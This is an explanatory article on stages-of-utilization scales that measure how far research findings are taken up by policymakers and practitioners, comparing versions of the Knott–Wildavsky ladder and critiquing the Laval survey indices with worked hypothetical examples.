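# Stages-of-utilization scales: measuring how deeply research is taken up

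## Why research use came to be measured in stages

Research utilization, or uptake, is the use of research findings by people outside the research community that produced them, such as ministry officials, nurses or company managers. A stages-of-utilization scale grades how far that use has progressed. At the lowest stage, someone has received a report. At higher stages, people have read it, cited it, adopted its recommendations and carried them out. At the highest stage, the problem that the research dealt with has changed. Researchers call the ordered set of stages a ladder.

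The best-known ladder of research use comes from a 1980 article by the American political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky. About two decades later, Réjean Landry and his colleagues at Laval University in Quebec turned it into survey questions. Part of the reason was financial. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) describes a growing demand for measurable results and universities under pressure from a public that doubted it was getting an adequate return on the research it paid for. Scholarship on research use offered many case studies and plenty of advice, but relatively little quantitative data.

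The measured rate of research use depends on what counts as use. Suppose ten officials receive a report, eight read it, three cite it in memos and one changes a rule because of it. The rate of use is then 100, 80, 30 or 10 per cent, and nothing in the facts shows which figure is right. Shafer's *Defining Utilization*, a paper on climate information from the Oklahoma Climatological Survey, likewise notes that people apply the word "utilization" both to receiving information and to a real effect on the problem, although the effect is much harder to achieve and even harder to trace to its source. A yes-or-no question about use combines all of these into one answer. It also doesn't show what the official who changed the rule would have done without the report.

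### Three kinds of use

A yes-or-no measure of research use hides both how far the research got and what purpose it served. Researchers have settled on three terms for purpose. A hypothetical study finding that teenagers learn more when the school day starts later can illustrate all three.

Instrumental use means research directly shapes a particular decision or practice. For example, a head teacher might read a study and move the first lesson from eight o'clock to nine.

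Conceptual use means research changes how people understand an issue without settling a particular decision. For example, a teacher might read the same study and stop thinking of drowsy pupils as lazy, but not change the timetable.

In symbolic use, people cite research to justify a position or a delay they chose for other reasons. For example, a head teacher agrees to a later school start because the bus company offered a cheaper contract, then cites a study at the parents' meeting to justify the decision.

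These three terms condense a longer list. In a 1979 article, the sociologist Carol Weiss separated the use of social science in public policy into seven meanings. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes them. Two are routes to instrumental use: basic research leads to an application, or research answers a question policymakers already have. Her "enlightenment" model is conceptual use on the scale of a whole society. Two more are symbolic. In the political model, the sides have already hardened and use research to support their positions. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter, because an agency funds research to deflect criticism, to borrow a scholar's prestige or to win academic allies who will defend its budget. Shafer's version of the list adds the study that an agency commissions to put off a decision, and which possibly nobody will read. Weiss's remaining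 two meanings fit the three terms less well. One is an interactive search in which researchers are only one group among journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups. In the other, research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time.

People move between the three kinds of use, and what they are doing at the time seems to matter as much as the content of the research. *Talk, trust and time*, a study of efforts to pass on research about violence against women, followed participants after workshops in 2006 and a forum in 2009. The workshops presented mostly descriptive studies, and everyone who reported using them afterwards described conceptual or symbolic use. The forum offered results and recommendations on screening, and participants gave a few examples of instrumental use. People who were in the middle of making a decision described specific applications. Those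 who were still planning, or who needed support for a decision already made, spoke of findings that helped them to "justify" or "convince". Some participants cited the research in support of what they already believed, whether or not the findings agreed with them. The groups were small and the participants reported their own use, so the study doesn't show how common each kind is. Still, these reports show why a yes-or-no measure of use would be inadequate, since it would count people who misread the findings together with people who applied them.

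The three terms describe what someone did with research but don't measure how deeply it was taken up. Landry and colleagues call them primitive and cite an earlier argument by the policy scholar Robert Rich that "conceptual" and "symbolic" are catchall categories. For example, an official who half remembers a briefing and one who has rethought a whole policy area both count as conceptual users.

### One decision, or many years of influence

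The disagreement over categories stems from a disagreement about what use is. On the event view, which Landry and colleagues call the product perspective, research is used when a single study leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the accompanying picture of decision-making, in which a lone decision-maker starts with a question, searches for research, appraises and weighs what they find, and applies it.

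Researchers who looked for events of this kind found few, and Weiss explained why by listing the conditions they require. There must be a well-defined decision, and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have worked out which information. The research must supply it in terms that match the choice at hand. The findings must be clear and strong, arrive while the decision is still open, and be both understandable and inoffensive to strong political interests. If each of these eight conditions held 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold about 6 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the conditions surely overlap in practice (an agency that has defined its decision well probably also knows what information it lacks). Still, an event that needs this many conditions is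 unlikely even if each one is fairly likely. Weiss thought single studies did sometimes change decisions directly, but usually "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

A second reason is that many decisions in organisations have no identifiable date. A precedent becomes fixed, a new manager brings different habits, or a stopgap becomes routine, and the result is a policy that nobody remembers choosing. Weiss called this "decision accretion". The phrase appears in the title of one of her two most cited works, according to *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field*, a citation analysis covering 1945 to 2004. When there is no formal choice to make, people don't look for evidence and instead act on what they already know. A search for the study that changed the decision therefore finds nothing, even if research supplied much of that knowledge.

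So the low counts had two sources. Direct use really was rare, and the event view had defined the other kinds out of existence.

In the process view, by contrast, many findings influence a decision over time, along with everything else that reaches the people involved. *Carrie Conaway recommends “Research for policy’s sake”* quotes Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway adds that this conceptual use is probably far more common than the instrumental use educators tend to assume. Shafer's example of conceptual use is climate change, where evidence of warming accumulated over many studies and altered the framing of the issue within about a decade, a change that can't be credited to any single paper. In his example of instrumental use, the George W. Bush administration put thirteen questions about climate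 science to the US National Academies of Sciences, a panel answered them, and the government reorganised its climate programmes so that senior officials took part. Even here, the visible change was in who handled the subject rather than in climate policy itself.

The process view is closer to how governments work, but it has drawbacks. Weiss herself warned that when ideas spread slowly, wrong generalisations travel as readily as sound ones, sensational work crowds out important work, and advocates of almost any policy can find some research in circulation to support them. The process view also makes use harder to measure. Claims of influence spread across hundreds of studies and twenty years are close to unfalsifiable, and a researcher whose report was ignored can always say that it contributed to the climate of opinion.

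A scale of stages is a compromise between the two views. Like the event view, it follows an identifiable piece of research or one researcher's work, but it also records what happens along the way. Landry and colleagues defend it for this reason, because they think a process of many stages describes utilization better than a product that arrives at the final decision. The compromise keeps some of the event view's faults. *Pathways to “Evidence-Informed” Policy and Practice* cautions that staged models, though useful, can make policymaking look logical and linear, when evidence rarely passes through it intact.

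### The article of 1980

The idea of measuring research use in stages began as part of a complaint about dissemination, the work of getting research results to the people who might use them. In the United States in the 1970s, dissemination was a government effort, most visibly in education. *Brokerage and the Research–Practice Gap* (2021) traces this effort to a 1969 report by Ronald Havelock and colleagues at the University of Michigan, which divided the path from research to practice into research, dissemination, diffusion and utilization. The report gave universities and brokering agencies shared responsibility for dissemination. It treated diffusion and utilization as largely natural processes within the school system, though ones that needed support. The federal government responded with several large experiments in brokering, which built on the Education Resources Information Center,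 a national store of education research, and on existing state and local bodies. The first, the Pilot State Dissemination Project, ran from 1969 to 1972. The secretary of health, education and welfare made the same complaint in a 1972 policy statement, quoted in *Ideal systems for research utilization*, which called the means of spreading worthwhile results "too feeble".

*If Dissemination is the Solution, What is the Problem?* (Knott and Wildavsky, 1980) questioned whether the remedy for weak dissemination was to strengthen it. The essay appeared in the first volume of the journal *Knowledge: Creation, Diffusion, Utilization*. Wildavsky, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, was known for his studies of government budgeting and of how federal programmes go wrong between Washington and the places meant to carry them out. Whether or not the essay was aimed at the education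 projects, its objection applied to them. Programmes of that type had already chosen dissemination as the solution, and it would work only if research was going unused because it had not reached people.

Later accounts of the essay preserve its central distinction between levels of use. Shafer lists seven "standards of utilization" from it: reception, cognition, reference, effort, adoption, implementation and impact. Each standard is a test of what counts as use, and the choice of standard affects what the analyst is responsible for. If reception is enough, the analyst's only duty, in Shafer's gloss, is to produce the information, whereas requiring impact makes the analyst answerable for much that is beyond their control. Keeping the levels apart also helps with the question in the essay's title, because research that stalls at different levels may need different remedies.

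Suppose a health agency finds that clinics are not following its guidance on hand-washing. If the guidance never arrived, the agency should fix its mailing list. If it arrived but nobody opened it, a one-page version might help. If the staff read it and disagree, they need better evidence or a conversation with someone they trust. If they agree but the clinic has too few sinks, more communication won't do much good. An agency that records only "not used" cannot tell these situations apart and will probably send the guidance again.

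Used this way, the ladder is a diagnostic tool. A bibliography of curriculum studies classes the essay as integrative inquiry and "speculative essay", which suggests that the seven levels began as a set of distinctions, and that other people collected the survey data later. Some later readers have instead treated the ladder as a ranking. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, presents it as a normative scale on which higher steps are better. Diagnosis doesn't require such a ranking, because an agency that wants its staff to understand a risk, and has no decision pending, has succeeded once they have read and understood the report.

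The habit that Knott and Wildavsky attacked continued for many years after their essay. KTDRR's *Utilization Measurement* is a guide for disability researchers whose funding rules used the phrase "dissemination and utilization". It observes that many of these researchers planned for dissemination and wondered why the phrase also included utilization.

### Why Landry's group chose this scale

By 1982, researchers could choose from several alternatives to Knott and Wildavsky's 1980 scale, including Hall's scales of levels of use and stages of concern, Johnson's evaluation utilization scale, Pelz and Horsley's research utilization index, Larsen's information utilization scale, and van de Vall and Bolas's scale of overall policy impact. Landry and colleagues rejected these alternatives as a group for giving too much weight to instrumental use, focusing too narrowly on particular uses such as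 evaluation, and relying too much on perceptions at the expense of observable behaviour. They did not specify which scales had which faults, but they wrote that Knott and Wildavsky's scale had none of them.

They gave the verdict in a sentence and ran no comparison, and parts of it are open to doubt. Shafer presents the same seven levels as examples of what could count as *instrumental* use, and a bias toward instrumental use is what the ladder was supposed to avoid. He has a point, since the upper stages all concern adopting and carrying out recommendations. The ladder also still relies on perceptions when it is used as a questionnaire. Landry's group asked researchers whether practitioners had read and understood their reports, which most researchers can only guess.

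Their other reasons hold up better. Scholars already cited the ladder often, and James Lester, in work published in 1990 (with a co-author, Wilds) and in 1993, had used it to build an index of utilization among officials in American state agencies. Such continuity was rare. In *Knowledge Creation, Diffusion, and Utilization* (1991), the founding editor of *Knowledge*, the journal that had printed the original essay, reviewed the field. He found its measurement problems still unsolved and complained that researchers kept starting from scratch when they could have built on one another's studies. A second team that reused an existing scale, even a flawed one, at least gave the field comparable results.

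## The seven stages and how their meanings changed

Researchers who used the scale after 1980 kept most of the seven stage names but changed what some of them meant. Two surveys that both report a figure for "reference" or "adoption" may therefore be counting different things, so their results may not be comparable.

Shafer and *Knowledge in process?* each give one-line definitions of all seven stages. The two sets mostly agree, and they usually differ where a stage is hard to define. The Dutch setting of *Knowledge in process?* is a good place to test the definitions. A 2003 amendment to Dutch public health law required every municipality to write a local health policy memorandum every four years and to base it on epidemiological research, the study of how illness and injury are distributed in a population. Regional health services, which the municipalities pay for, carry out that research.

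Suppose one of these services studies falls among residents over 75 in a small town. It finds that an unusual number of broken hips result from falls on one stretch of pavement between a block of flats and the shops, where tree roots have lifted the slabs. The service recommends relaying the pavement and putting up a handrail, and sends its report to the town's alderman for health, the member of the local executive who will be responsible for the next memorandum.

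### From delivery to a changed mind

At the first stage, reception, the results have reached someone who could use them. Reception requires only delivery, so the alderman has received the report once it is in her inbox, even if she never opens it. A copy on the health service's website is a borderline case, because she could find it but nobody has delivered it to her. If that counted as reception, everyone would have received every public document.

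Cognition requires the alderman to have read the report and understood it. Shafer's definition requires only reading, while *Knowledge in process?* adds understanding. The difference matters when someone skims a report and misunderstands it. Suppose the alderman glances at a chart of hip fractures, assumes that old people mostly fall in the bathroom, and orders a leaflet about bath mats. She has more or less read the report and has acted on what she took from it. But she could not correctly state its main finding, which is the simplest test of understanding, so her case belongs at reception. An analyst who skips this test may well record the leaflet as a successful use of the research.

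At the third stage, reference, the results have changed how someone thinks. The name is easier to understand as short for "frame of reference", the set of assumptions through which a person looks at an issue. Before the report, the alderman thought of falls as a medical matter for doctors and physiotherapists. Now she also thinks of them as a matter of street maintenance. This change took more than understanding, because a reader can follow an argument and still reject it. *Knowledge in process?* sorts seventeen barriers to research use into four groups, one of which is acceptance, the degree to which a person believes the findings. People may doubt the evidence or distrust whoever produced it, or the findings may clash with what they already believe.

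Readers who already agreed with a report are harder to place. If the alderman had suspected the pavement for years, the report gives her no new belief, though it may make her confident enough to defend her hunch in a meeting. On a strict reading, she has not reached the reference stage. It seems more sensible to count a large change in confidence too, because otherwise the officials who know their town best would get the lowest scores.

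### From trying to succeeding

The first three stages can all happen without anyone else noticing. Effort is easier to see because it requires an action aimed at getting the results into policy. For Shafer, the decision-maker uses the report to persuade others. *Knowledge in process?* defines effort more broadly, covering attempts in general, including those that fail. If the alderman asks the roads department to price the repair, she has reached this stage, even if the department turns her down. Forwarding the report to a colleague with the word "interesting" isn't enough, because she hasn't asked for anything. A request for a second study is ambiguous, because she may be building a stronger case or putting the matter off, and for some months an observer won't be able to tell which.

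Adoption is the stage at which an institution makes a decision. In Shafer's version, a council or other governing body must adopt at least one of the report's recommendations, so a vote to relay the pavement is enough even if the councillors reject the handrail. If they approve the repair but leave it out of the budget, it has reached adoption but no later stage.

A decision to stop doing something should count too. *Looking for interaction*, a survey of Dutch local health officials, asked whether research results had led to new policy actions and, separately, whether they had ended existing ones. If the report led the council to cancel a poorly targeted exercise class to pay for the pavement, a question about new programmes alone would miss the cancellation.

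Some research has little chance of reaching adoption because it makes no specific recommendation. According to *Knowledge in process?*, epidemiologists in the regional services mostly described the population's health, linked it to preventable risks and concluded that "something must be done". They paid less attention to what should be done. If the report on falls had ended there, the councillors could have agreed with all of it and still had no recommendation to vote on. The paper's definition of adoption requires the results to directly influence the policy process and the "context" of the policy, which may be a slip for "content". A council that read a purely descriptive report and thought of the pavement repair itself would meet this looser definition but not Shafer's.

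Implementation means that the decision has become practice. In the town, someone can check this by walking down the street. Suppose the roads department responds to the vote by adding a line about raised slabs to its inspection form, and the inspectors leave the line blank. The town is still at adoption, because nobody is doing anything differently. An auditor who saw only the form, though, might conclude that the department had made the recommendation part of its operations, which is roughly how Shafer words implementation. If a crew relays half the stretch before the money runs out, the case is harder to classify, because a yes-or-no stage doesn't allow for partial completion. The best an analyst can do is record how much of the work is finished.

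The last stage, impact, requires a change in the problem itself, which here means fewer broken hips than there would have been without the report. Counting falls before and after the repair isn't enough to show this. Falls might drop because a mild winter kept the pavement free of ice. They might also rise because forty more pensioners moved into the flats, but if the new slabs prevented several accidents, the report has still had an impact. The research must also be part of the cause. *Knowledge in process?* describes impact as a successful policy that research results initiated. If the roads department had scheduled the repair before the report arrived, the residents would be just as safe, but the researchers could not take credit.

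The seven stages describe different people and groups. Receiving, reading, reconsidering and arguing are things one person does, while a council adopts, a road crew implements, and impact concerns the residents. This makes it difficult to grade an institution on the lower stages. If two of fifteen councillors have read the report, it is unclear whether the council has reached cognition, and neither set of definitions has a rule for this. *Knowledge in process?* proposes describing individuals by the three kinds of use (instrumental, conceptual and symbolic) and the policy process as a whole by an adapted ladder. That is tidier, but someone still has to decide how many people must read a report before the stage counts as reached.

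### How later versions reworded the stages

Landry and colleagues reduced the scale to six stages for their survey of Canadian social scientists, published in 2001. In 2003 the Laval group published another six-stage version, for officials in Canadian government agencies, with a new stage called discussion. A version published in a health-policy journal in 2019 went back to seven stages but kept discussion. It grouped the stages under two unnumbered headings, awareness and effort, so effort was no longer a stage itself.

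| Stage | 2010 summary in *Knowledge in process?* | 2001 survey of researchers by Landry and colleagues | 2003 survey of officials | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reception: actors receive the results | Transmission: I sent my results to the practitioners concerned | Reception: I received research relevant to my work | Reception: people receive the information, or it is within their reach |
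| 2 | Cognition: actors read and understand the results | Cognition: practitioners read and understood my reports | Cognition: I read and understood the research I received | Cognition: people read, digest and understand the information |
| 3 | Reference: the results change how actors think | Reference: practitioners cited my work in their reports, studies and strategies | Discussion: I took part in meetings about the research | Discussion: people alter their frames of reference |
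| 4 | Effort: actors try to get the results into policy, even if they fail | Effort: practitioners tried to adopt my results | Reference: I cited the research in my own reports | Reference: the information influences action |
| 5 | Adoption: the results directly influence the policy | Influence: my results influenced practitioners' choices and decisions | Adoption: I made efforts to favour the use of the research | Adoption: "influences, outcomes and results" |
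| 6 | Implementation: the results become practice | Application: practitioners applied and extended my results | Influence: the research influenced decisions in my unit | Implementation: adopted information becomes practice |
| 7 | Impact: the policy that came from the research succeeds | No such stage | No such stage | Impact: the information brings tangible benefits |

The meaning of the reference stage changed the most. In the 2010 summary, as in Shafer's, it means that research changed how someone thinks. In both Laval surveys, it means that someone cited the research. The group probably changed it because they had criticised other scales for relying on perceptions at the expense of observable behaviour. A researcher can observe a citation in a ministry's strategy paper but not a change in an official's thinking.

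Citing research and changing one's mind because of it can each happen without the other, however. Because the law required Dutch municipalities to base their memoranda on epidemiological research, the civil servant who drafts one has a good reason to cite the report on falls whether or not anybody in the town hall has learned from it. The alderman may have changed her mind about what causes falls and told three colleagues, without any of this leading to a citation. Under the 2010 wording, she has reached the reference stage and the civil servant has not, while the Laval wording gives the opposite result.

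The new wording also left a gap in the ladder. *Knowledge in process?* compares the stages with the three kinds of use and finds that conceptual use overlaps with reference. That is true only if reference means changed thinking. If it means citation, the ladder has no stage for an official who read the research and came to see the problem differently but had no decision to make. Landry and colleagues had preferred this ladder partly because they thought its rivals gave too much weight to instrumental use, yet their rewording removed the stage that best captured conceptual use.

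Readers were unlikely to notice the change. *Knowledge in process?* cites both the 2001 article and Knott and Wildavsky's original essay as sources for the ladder, but defines reference in the sense that the 2001 article had dropped. It also announces a plan to translate and adapt the Laval questionnaires for Dutch use. Unless someone rewrote the reference item, Dutch officials would have answered a question about citations, and the analysts would have read the answers as evidence of changed thinking.

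In the 2019 version, "reference" has a third meaning. It means that the information influences action, which is close to what other versions call influence. Changed frames of reference now belong to the discussion stage. In the 2003 survey, discussion meant going to meetings about the research, which an official can do without changing any assumptions.

Researchers can survey people about changes in their thinking instead of using citations as a stand-in. *Looking for interaction* measured conceptual use with three questions. Officials reported whether research had improved their understanding of health problems and their causes in the region, whether it had done the same for their own municipality, and whether it had led to new long-term ideas for projects or policies. The researchers first tested their questions on ten people who worked in public health. They asked several questions about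 each kind of use because each can mean several things, and an earlier survey had asked only one. The answers are still self-reports, and few officials will say that a study taught them nothing. But the questions are about what people think, and a ladder could include one of them alongside a separate item on citations.

The meaning of adoption has changed almost as much as that of reference. For Shafer, it is a decision by a governing body. In the 2003 survey, an official reaches adoption by making efforts to favour the use of the research, which was only the effort stage in the older versions. The alderman who asked for a price and was turned down would therefore count as an adopter. The 2001 survey has no adoption stage. Its nearest equivalent is influence, which is a weaker condition. If the councillors read the report, decide that new slabs are too expensive, and pay for better street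 lighting instead, the report has influenced their choice even though they adopted none of its recommendations.

Both Laval versions also leave out impact. This is reasonable for a questionnaire, because the researchers who wrote the report on falls could not reliably judge whether it had prevented any without hospital records and a comparison town. But the omission changes what the highest stage means. If the road crew lays the new slabs badly and residents keep tripping over them, the researchers can still truthfully report the highest stage, that someone applied their results. In the 2010 and 2019 versions, this case would rank one stage below the top.

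Even the lowest stage differs between versions. In the 2001 survey it is transmission, which only requires the researcher to send the report. Officials in the 2003 survey reported whether they had received research. In the 2019 version, it is enough for information to be within reach, so the copy on the health service's website would count, even though it did not count as delivered.

### Why the scores do not line up

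Suppose the alderman has read the report, changed her mind about falls and asked the roads department for a price. She has cited nothing and attended no meetings about the research, and the council has not voted. On the 2010 ladder she is at effort, the fourth stage of seven. On the 2001 ladder she is also at effort, the fourth stage of six, although she has skipped the third. By the 2003 wording her request counts as adoption, the fifth stage of six, although she has skipped the third and fourth. On the 2019 ladder she is at the third or fourth stage of seven, depending on whether asking for a price counts as action. Converting these positions to percentages doesn't make them comparable, because the same actions would score about 57 per cent on the 2010 ladder, 67 on the 2001 ladder and 83 on the 2003 ladder.

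When many answers are added up, differences in how the stages are defined can look like differences in how research is used. Imagine that officials in 100 towns receive similar reports. Sixty read and understand them, and forty come to see the problem differently. Fifty cite the report, mostly because the law expects it. Thirty press for its recommendations, and in ten towns the council adopts one. A survey that used the 2010 definitions, with Shafer's test for adoption, would put reference at 40 per cent and adoption at 10. A survey that used the 2003 items would put them at 50 and 30. Anyone who compared the two surveys by stage name would conclude that adoption was three times as high in the second, and might look for the cause in what the towns did, even though both surveys describe the same towns.

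No conversion factor can correct for this, because the size and even the direction of the gap depend on local habits. The citation wording gives the higher figure for reference where the law requires citations, but would probably give the lower one in a town hall where people settle things by talking. The stages can't be matched by number either, because the fourth stage is effort in the 2001 and 2010 versions and reference in the other two, which define reference differently.

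A fair comparison has to use the answers to individual items and match items that measure the same thing, whatever their headings. The effort stage of 2010, for example, is closer to the adoption item of 2003 than to anything called reference. Cognition is the best candidate for a direct match, since all four versions define it as reading and understanding. But the 2001 survey relied on researchers' guesses about their readers, while the 2003 survey relied on the readers' own answers, and readers may sincerely believe they understood a report when they did not.

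## The survey instruments and how they score depth

A questionnaire can ask about each stage of the ladder separately, but researchers then have to turn the answers into a measure of depth. They have done this by adding up weighted answers, counting the stages a respondent has passed, or letting respondents name the highest stage they have reached. The same person can score near the top of the ladder by one method and at the bottom by another.

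The surveys also differ in who answers them. User reports come from people who might use research, such as officials, while producer reports come from the researchers who did the work.

### Officials first, then researchers

The earliest ladder surveys, Lester's studies of American state officials, collected reports from the users of research. Landry and colleagues describe his index as cumulative, meaning that an official who reaches one stage should have passed all the earlier ones. The Laval group adopted the idea and in 1998 surveyed both university researchers and government officials.

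The producer reports came from a seventeen-question survey mailed to 3,252 people in social science departments at 55 Canadian universities. Of these, 1,388 sent it back. The survey team discarded 159 replies, mostly because the address was wrong or the recipient was an administrator, retired or on sabbatical. That left 1,229 usable replies, 38 per cent of the mailing list.

The main question was "Please indicate what has become of your research of the last five years". Respondents answered it for each of the six stages, from transmission to application, on a scale of 1 (never), 2 (rarely), 3 (sometimes), 4 (usually) and 5 (always). The group then counted each answer of "sometimes" or better as a pass and the rest as fails. They counted the stages in order, so a researcher who failed at one stage was not counted at any later stage.

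By this count, 412 researchers, about a third, passed all six stages. Another 361, or 29 per cent, failed at the first stage because they rarely or never sent their results to practitioners.

The one-third figure is a share of researchers, not the share of research that practitioners applied. A sociologist with ten studies, two of which led a city to change its housing rules, could fairly answer "sometimes" and so reach the top of the scale. Because the question covers five years of work at once, the survey scores researchers and can't show how far any particular finding was taken up.

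For the user reports, the group obtained usable answers from 833 officials in Canadian government agencies, a response rate of 35 per cent. The officials reported on their own behaviour at each of the six stages in the version published in 2003. They chose from the same five answers, plus "does not apply", which scored 0.

A later survey went back to the seven original stages. *A systematic review of the psychometric properties of self-report research utilization measures*, by Squires, Estabrooks and colleagues (2011), describes a questionnaire that Belkhodja, Amara, Landry and Ouimet published in 2007 for managers in Canadian health ministries and regional health authorities. It had one item for each stage, with answers from "never" to "very often". The small change in the top answer, from "always" to "very often", matters because a manager who uses research every week, but not for every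 decision, can truthfully tick only the second.

### How the utilization index works

For the officials, the Laval group calculated a utilization index, a single number made by weighting and adding a respondent's answers. They multiplied each answer by the number of its stage and added the results:

index = (1 × reception) + (2 × cognition) + (3 × discussion) + (4 × reference) + (5 × adoption) + (6 × influence)

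The weights add up to 21, so an official who answers "always" (5) to everything scores 5 × 21 = 105, the maximum. Answering "never" (1) throughout gives 21, "rarely" gives 42 and "sometimes" gives 63.

A person who never uses research therefore scores 21 out of 105, which looks like 20 per cent use. Only someone who ticks "does not apply" six times can score zero. This affects the survey's main result, the mean scores by policy domain, which ranged from 41.03 to 56.62. These are 39 and 54 per cent of the maximum, but 24 and 42 per cent when measured from the real floor of 21. The highest domain is 38 per cent ahead of the lowest by the first method and 78 per cent ahead by the second, although the answers are the same. Neither ratio means much, because the floor depends only on the decision to number "never" as 1.

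The means are safer to interpret as answers on the scale. The lowest domain mean is equivalent to every official answering slightly below "rarely" at every stage. In the domain with the most use, the average official's answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes", still some way short of "sometimes".

The index also doesn't show at which stages the use takes place. Suppose one official answers 4, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1. She usually receives research and always reads, discusses and cites it, but she rarely pushes for its use and it never influences a decision in her unit. Her score is 4 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 10 + 6 = 65. A colleague answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5. He never receives, reads, discusses or cites research, but he always pushes for its use and it always influences his unit's decisions, perhaps because an adviser tells him what the studies recommend. His score is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 25 + 30, which is also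 65.

Their tie depends on the weights. If all six stages counted equally, she would lead by 22 to 14. If each weight were the square of the stage number, he would lead by 335 to 235. Landry and colleagues justify a rising scale by presuming that each stage is more important than the one before, which is reasonable for an agency that wants research to affect decisions. But this doesn't establish how much more important each stage is, and no measurement supports weighting influence exactly six times as heavily as reception, as the index does.

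A respondent can score well on the lower stages alone, even though the higher stages carry more weight. An official who always receives, reads, discusses and cites research, but never tries to get it used and never sees it influence anything, scores 50 + 11 = 61, which is higher than the mean in the highest-scoring domain.

The "does not apply" option causes a different problem. Two officials might both answer "usually" for every stage that applies to them, but one has a job that involves no report-writing. She ticks "does not apply" for citing research in her own reports and loses 16 points, so she scores 68 to her colleague's 84 because of her job description. Averaging over only the stages that apply would avoid this, but it would compare people on different sets of stages.

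Finally, the answers are relative frequencies, so the index doesn't measure how much research they refer to. An official who sees two studies a year and acts on both may answer "always", while one who sees two hundred and acts on twenty will probably answer "rarely", despite acting on ten times as many.

### What a high alpha does and doesn't show

The officials' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. Alpha measures how strongly the items on a scale vary together, and researchers often treat 0.70 as good enough for comparing groups. If the six items vary by similar amounts, an alpha of 0.89 implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between pairs of items. Officials who scored high on one stage tended to score high on the others.

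Alpha doesn't depend on the order of the items, so a value of 0.89 doesn't show that the stages form a ladder. The calculation compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items, and the result would be the same if influence came first. An alpha of 0.89 is consistent with people moving through the stages one at a time, but it is equally consistent with a general liking for research that makes some officials answer "usually" to everything. It could also reflect a shared habit of exaggeration, because people who overstate their use at every stage raise the correlations between items.

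A low alpha can also mislead. The Dutch survey of 155 local health officials in *Looking for interaction* had two questions on instrumental use, one about starting policy activities and one about stopping them. The alpha for the pair was 0.23, and the researchers combined answers only when alpha was above 0.60, so they used only the question about starting activities in their main analysis.

There is no evidence that the question about ending a programme, which was discarded under a rule meant to improve the scale, was a bad one. Ending a programme is a different act from starting one, and 91 per cent of the officials chose the lowest answer for it. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, an item can't vary much with anything else. Without this question, the scale can miss a rare but important form of use.

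That survey measured the three kinds of use instead of stages, because the researchers had noticed in earlier case studies that people could apply the same research in several ways. Officials rated each statement from 1 ("not applicable in my situation") to 5 ("strongly applicable"). Conceptual use had the highest means, between 2.77 and 2.80. The two questions on symbolic use averaged 2.10 and 2.34, and the two on instrumental use averaged 2.17 and 1.15. The lowest answer combined two situations that the Laval group had kept apart. An official whose job involved no policy programmes and an official who had ignored the research when designing one would both have ticked "not applicable".

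### Asking for the highest stage

Two Swiss studies surveyed researchers using a simpler version of the ladder. Both covered the r4d programme, in which the Swiss government's development agency and national science foundation fund research partnerships with institutions in poorer countries.

In *Utilization of research knowledge in sustainable development pathways*, Jacobi, Llanque and Bieri (2020) used a survey and interviews to gather data from 22 projects in 36 countries. They treated six stages of use as separate indicators and found that several occurred at the same time, even while the projects were still running.

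Eschen, Mbaabu and colleagues (2021), in *Factors enhancing the level of utilisation of research knowledge on ecosystems*, asked instead for a single level. In late 2019 they sent an online questionnaire to 150 members of eight project teams, from coordinators to students. Each respondent named the level that the project had aimed for and the level it had achieved, at five geographic scales from local to global. The levels were the six stages of the Laval researchers' survey, numbered from 1 (transmission) to 6 (application). The team received 32 replies, analysed 29 and interviewed eleven of the respondents. (A policy brief, the r4d programme's *Bridging the science-practitioner gap in ecosystem research for development* (2021), gives 31 responses in its infographic and 29 in its account of the methods.)

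Achieved use was on average 0.77 of a stage below the target. It averaged between effort and influence locally, and between cognition and reference globally. Averaging treats all the steps as the same size, so going from sending a report to having it read counts as much as going from influencing a decision to seeing the results applied. An average can also fall where no respondent placed the work. If half the respondents say "transmission" and half say "application", the mean is 3.5, between reference and effort.

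Jacobi and colleagues found that people used the knowledge mostly for national policymaking, while Eschen and colleagues found significantly higher levels of use locally than nationally. Their samples differ, but both findings could hold even for the same projects. Research might reach many national policy documents and go no further, while a few villages change how they manage their land. The first study would then show more use nationally, and the second deeper use locally.

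The table below compares the three scoring methods on invented answers from six people, using the five response options from the Laval surveys. The last column applies the Swiss idea of a highest stage, counting a stage as reached if the person answered at least "sometimes".

| Answers for stages 1 to 6 | Weighted index (maximum 105) | Stages passed in order | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
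| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 0 | None |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 42 | 0 | None |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 61 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 63 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 | 65 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 65 | 0 | 6 |

Counting the stages passed in order separates the two officials who tied at 65, but it gives the one whose unit always acts on research the same score as someone who never uses any. Scoring by the highest stage reached puts him at the top and ignores the four stages he skipped. The person who answers "rarely" throughout fails every stage under the pass rule, but her index of 42 is slightly above the mean of the lowest-scoring policy domain in the officials' survey. A published score is hard to interpret without the answers to the separate items.

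### Researchers and officials as witnesses

The Canadian producer and user surveys can't be compared directly because researchers reported on their own work, while officials reported on any research relevant to their own work. Suppose fifty researchers each influence a decision by a different official in a ministry of a thousand officials, and the ministry uses no other research. If everyone answers truthfully, the producer survey would put influence at 100 per cent, but the user survey would put it at 5 per cent because research didn't influence the other 950 officials.

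Researchers and officials also each see only some of the stages of use. Researchers mostly have to guess who read their reports, and officials may not know that the briefing that changed their minds was based on a university study.

Memory probably distorts producer and user reports in opposite directions. A researcher looking back over five years is more likely to remember a call from a minister's office than the many studies that nobody acknowledged, which would inflate producer reports. An official may keep an idea but forget its source, so user reports would understate use, especially conceptual use. In earlier case studies, the Dutch researchers found that people sometimes struggled to recall their contacts with researchers because both the research and the policy had gone on for years.

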